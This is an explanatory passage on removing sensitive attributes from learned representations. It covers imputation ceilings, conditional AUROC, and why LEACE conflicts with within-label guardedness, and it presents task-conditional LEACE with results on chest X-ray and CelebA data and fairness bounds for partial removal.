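When a task label is associated with an attribute, anyone who learns the label can guess the attribute more accurately. He et al. call this *imputation* and distinguish it from conditional leakage. In their example, a hospital shares vectors instead of X-rays so that others can diagnose one disease. The hospital has agreed to reveal the diagnosis and whatever can be inferred from it, so a privacy audit should measure only what the vectors reveal beyond that.

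The highest AUROC for the attribute that someone can achieve from the label alone is

½ + |π₁ − π₀| / 2.

With base rates of 50% for men and 20% for women, this *imputation ceiling* is 0.65. In random pairs of one man and one woman, the man is ill and the woman healthy in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of pairs. Both have the same diagnosis in another 50%, which count half, so the total is 40% + 25% = 65%.

If a representation has no conditional leakage, no probe can exceed the ceiling. In the Dutch data, the base rates of 20% and 62% give a ceiling of 0.71. The probe scored 0.77 on the untreated representation and 0.68 after within-label removal, which is about what it should score if sex can be inferred only through occupation. For edema, the ceiling is about 0.55, so the association between sex and disease explains very little of the probe's score of 0.98.

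A score below the ceiling doesn't prove that conditional leakage is absent. When Wang and colleagues compared model leakage with dataset leakage, they used the same kind of label-only baseline, and their comparison has the same weakness. He and colleagues therefore also measure *conditional AUROC*, which compares only people with the same label:

conditional AUROC = v₀ · AUROC(A | Y = 0) + v₁ · AUROC(A | Y = 1),

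where v₀ and v₁ are proportional to the number of possible pairs from different groups within each label. A representation without conditional leakage gives 0.5. An average of 0.5 can also hide opposite results for the two labels, so the AUROC for each label needs checking too.

### Why the two kinds of linear guardedness conflict

LEACE gives the groups the same mean vector over the whole population, which prevents linear probes that pool the labels from detecting the attribute. To prevent detection within each label, the groups must also have equal means among the positives and among the negatives. He et al. proved that if the task and attribute are associated, no representation can meet both requirements and still let a linear head separate the average positive case from the average negative one.

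Suppose a linear score averages g₁ for positive cases and g₀ for negative ones, and these averages are the same in both groups. Group a then has the mean score g₀ + π_a(g₁ − g₀), and the group means differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀).

Whole-population guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score no longer separates positive from negative cases on average.

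To see what LEACE does instead, suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for ill people and 0 for healthy ones, and the second is 1 for men and 0 for women. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the group means differ by 0.3 in the first number and 1 in the second. LEACE removes the direction (0.3, 1), and the only information that survives is the first number minus 0.3 times the second:

| | Ill | Healthy | Group mean |
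|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Women | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The group means are now equal, but men score 0.3 lower than women with the same diagnosis. A probe given the diagnosis can use this difference to predict gender. The distance between ill men and healthy women has also shrunk from 1 to 0.7, so a linear head will confuse these two groups more often when the vectors contain noise.

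He and colleagues derived a formula for this loss, assuming that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in every group. Suppose a linear head ranks an ill person above a healthy person of the same sex 80% of the time. After LEACE, it would rank an ill man above a healthy woman only 72% of the time, but an ill woman above a healthy man 86% of the time. In this example, pairs of an ill man and a healthy woman are four times as common as pairs of an ill woman and a healthy man, so the overall AUROC would fall from 0.80 to about 0.77.

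Neither SPLINCE nor perfect nonlinear erasure can avoid the conflict. SPLINCE preserves the linear task signal that makes conditional leakage unavoidable. Perfect nonlinear erasure makes the representation independent of the attribute, but if the representation carries information about an associated label, it must have conditional leakage.

### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues therefore change what LEACE removes by changing the projection Q in its formula. They call this method *task-conditional LEACE*, or TC-LEACE. In LEACE, Q projects onto one direction, the whitened covariance between the vector and the attribute. In TC-LEACE, Q projects onto up to two directions, Wc₀ and Wc₁, where W is the whitening matrix and c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the vector and the attribute among negative and positive cases, respectively.

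Fitting TC-LEACE requires the diagnosis and sex of each person in the fitting data, but the hospital can then apply the same edit to any new vector without knowing either. In the example above, men and women with the same diagnosis differ only in the second number, so TC-LEACE removes the direction (0, 1) and leaves the first number unchanged.

After the edit, the groups have equal means within each task label in the fitting data. Their overall means still differ, but only because the labels occur in different proportions in each group. As with LEACE, nonlinear probes may still recover the attribute.

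### Chest tubes and treatment history

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the image shows a chest tube, which doctors use to drain air from around the lung. The tube is a sign of the patient's treatment history, and it is much more strongly associated with the task than one would usually expect gender or race to be. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one, which gives an imputation ceiling of 0.886.

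These are the AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays:

| Measure | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within labels | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within labels, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

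The LEACE vectors would pass an ordinary audit, because the probe's 0.804 is below the ceiling, and TC-LEACE would look worse than LEACE. Among images with the same label, however, the two leak about equally, and a linear head loses four times as much accuracy with LEACE as with TC-LEACE. As the theory predicts, 73% of the loss from LEACE came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. Collapsed lungs with a tube had been easier to detect than those without, but became harder to detect after LEACE.

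TC-LEACE did better than LEACE even on images without a chest tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.808. This suggests that its advantage does not come only from preserving chest tubes as a shortcut, which classifiers are known to use to recognise collapsed lungs.

TC-LEACE's guarantee was weak on new patients because few images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. About 100 such images were available to fit one of the two directions in a vector of 768 numbers. When the researchers instead fitted TC-LEACE on the vectors to be released, a linear probe's AUROC for the tube fell to 0.502 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.483 among those with one. With LEACE, the AUROCs were still 0.564 and 0.530.

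A simpler edit, which subtracts the attribute's estimated average effect from the vector of everyone who has the attribute, made the attribute easier to detect. A nonlinear probe's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944. The subtraction shifts the whole group by the same amount, including along the direction that indicates the diagnosis, and a probe given the diagnosis can detect that shift.

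### Attributes of faces

He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with four encoders. In each pair, one attribute served as the task label and the other as the sensitive attribute. Most of the attributes, such as eyeglasses or black hair, aren't actually sensitive, so these experiments test the methods in general rather than the removal of gender specifically.

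After LEACE, linear probes that pooled the labels reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on new people. Nonlinear probes reached 0.86 to 0.90, and the conditional AUROC was just as high. LEACE left between 91% and 97% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the distance of the conditional AUROC from 0.5.

Most pairs were only weakly associated, and the choice between LEACE and TC-LEACE hardly mattered for them. In the most strongly associated third, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of a linear head's loss of accuracy in comparisons between groups. In the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. The planned test over all 85 pairs showed no significant advantage for TC-LEACE after correction for multiple testing. With only measurements from before the erasure, the formula for the loss had an average error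 of about 0.003, so one can estimate the loss from LEACE in advance.

### What balancing changes

If the base rates are equal, meaning each task label makes up the same proportion of both groups, the lower limit on errors is zero and a representation can satisfy both whole-population and within-label guardedness. Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting examples to equalise the base rates while the network learns its representation.

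Balanced data don't guarantee that removing the attribute over the whole population also removes it within labels. He and colleagues show this with the *exclusive-or* of label and attribute, a digit that is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 1 |
| Women | 1 | 0 |

If all four combinations are equally common, half of the men and half of the women have the digit 1, so the digit alone does not help predict gender. But anyone who also knows the label can infer the person's gender from the digit with certainty.

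This digit is useless for the task because it is also independent of the label. A useful representation can have a milder form of the same problem, as did the earlier one-digit representation of balanced tweets, which matched the true sentiment for 90% of men and 60% of women. Even linear leakage can survive LEACE on balanced data. If men average higher than women among positive cases and lower by the same amount among negative cases, the two groups have the same overall average and LEACE changes nothing. TC-LEACE would remove both differences.

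Balancing the training data also doesn't change the base rates among the people the model will later assess. If those rates differ between groups, the conflict returns. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With whole-population removal, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With within-label removal, the equalized-odds gap stayed low, going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

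Within-label removal is more stable because it doesn't depend on how common each label is. If ill men and ill women have the same distribution of representations, they still will when more men fall ill. But this holds only if the disease looks the same in each group of the new population as it did in that group before.

### The case for partial removal

The theorems about perfect removal don't show that weaker removal is harmful. Zhao and Gordon also proved a version of their bound for a head with a parity gap Δ:

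e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − Δ.

Allowing some gap therefore lowers the minimum error. They trained a network on American census data to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. An adversary tried to predict sex from the last hidden layer:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Parity gap | Difference between the groups' error rates |
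|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.189 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.113 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.032 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.028 | 0.112 |

With a weight of 5, the parity gap fell by more than four fifths while the error rose by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 added 3.5 percentage points of error and hardly changed the gap. These figures measure only decisions, so the network may still have encoded sex, as adversarially trained networks usually do.

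Zhao and Gordon also proved that similar representations lead to similar error rates for two groups if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both. They say the experiment supports this, but the difference in error rates barely changed.

The case for removal is stronger in the X-ray experiments. At a medium setting, whole-population removal lowered the equalized-odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.01 for an enlarged heart. At the strongest setting, both gaps were 0.05. The medium setting kept the AUROC for both tasks within 0.005 of the untreated networks' values and distorted the predicted risks less than the strongest setting did.

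Partial removal can work this well because a network often encodes far more about an attribute than the task requires, as the gap between 0.98 and the ceiling of 0.55 shows for edema. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have reported benefits because their methods removed only some of the information. They recommend reducing the encoded information to the minimum needed for accurate, robust and fair prediction, and they see no reason to prefer whole-population removal to within-label removal.

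One reason to prefer it is distrust of whoever will use the representation. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, describe a credit bureau that cleans its data before passing them to a bank, under the supervision of a regulator. The bank may care only about profit, so the bureau wants a limit on how unequal any of the bank's decisions can be. They proved that the parity gap of any decision based on the cleaned data is at most

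2b − 1,

where b is the average of the two groups' accuracies under the best possible probe for the attribute. If that probe is right for 55% of each group, no decision can have a parity gap above 10 percentage points. Partial removal therefore gives a partial guarantee, although an audit can't establish it by testing a few probes, because a better one may exist.

McNamara and colleagues (2019) call the loss from this protection the "cost of mistrust", because the same restrictions also apply to users who would have treated both groups fairly. A hospital that trains its own head can avoid this loss by testing and correcting the head's decisions directly.
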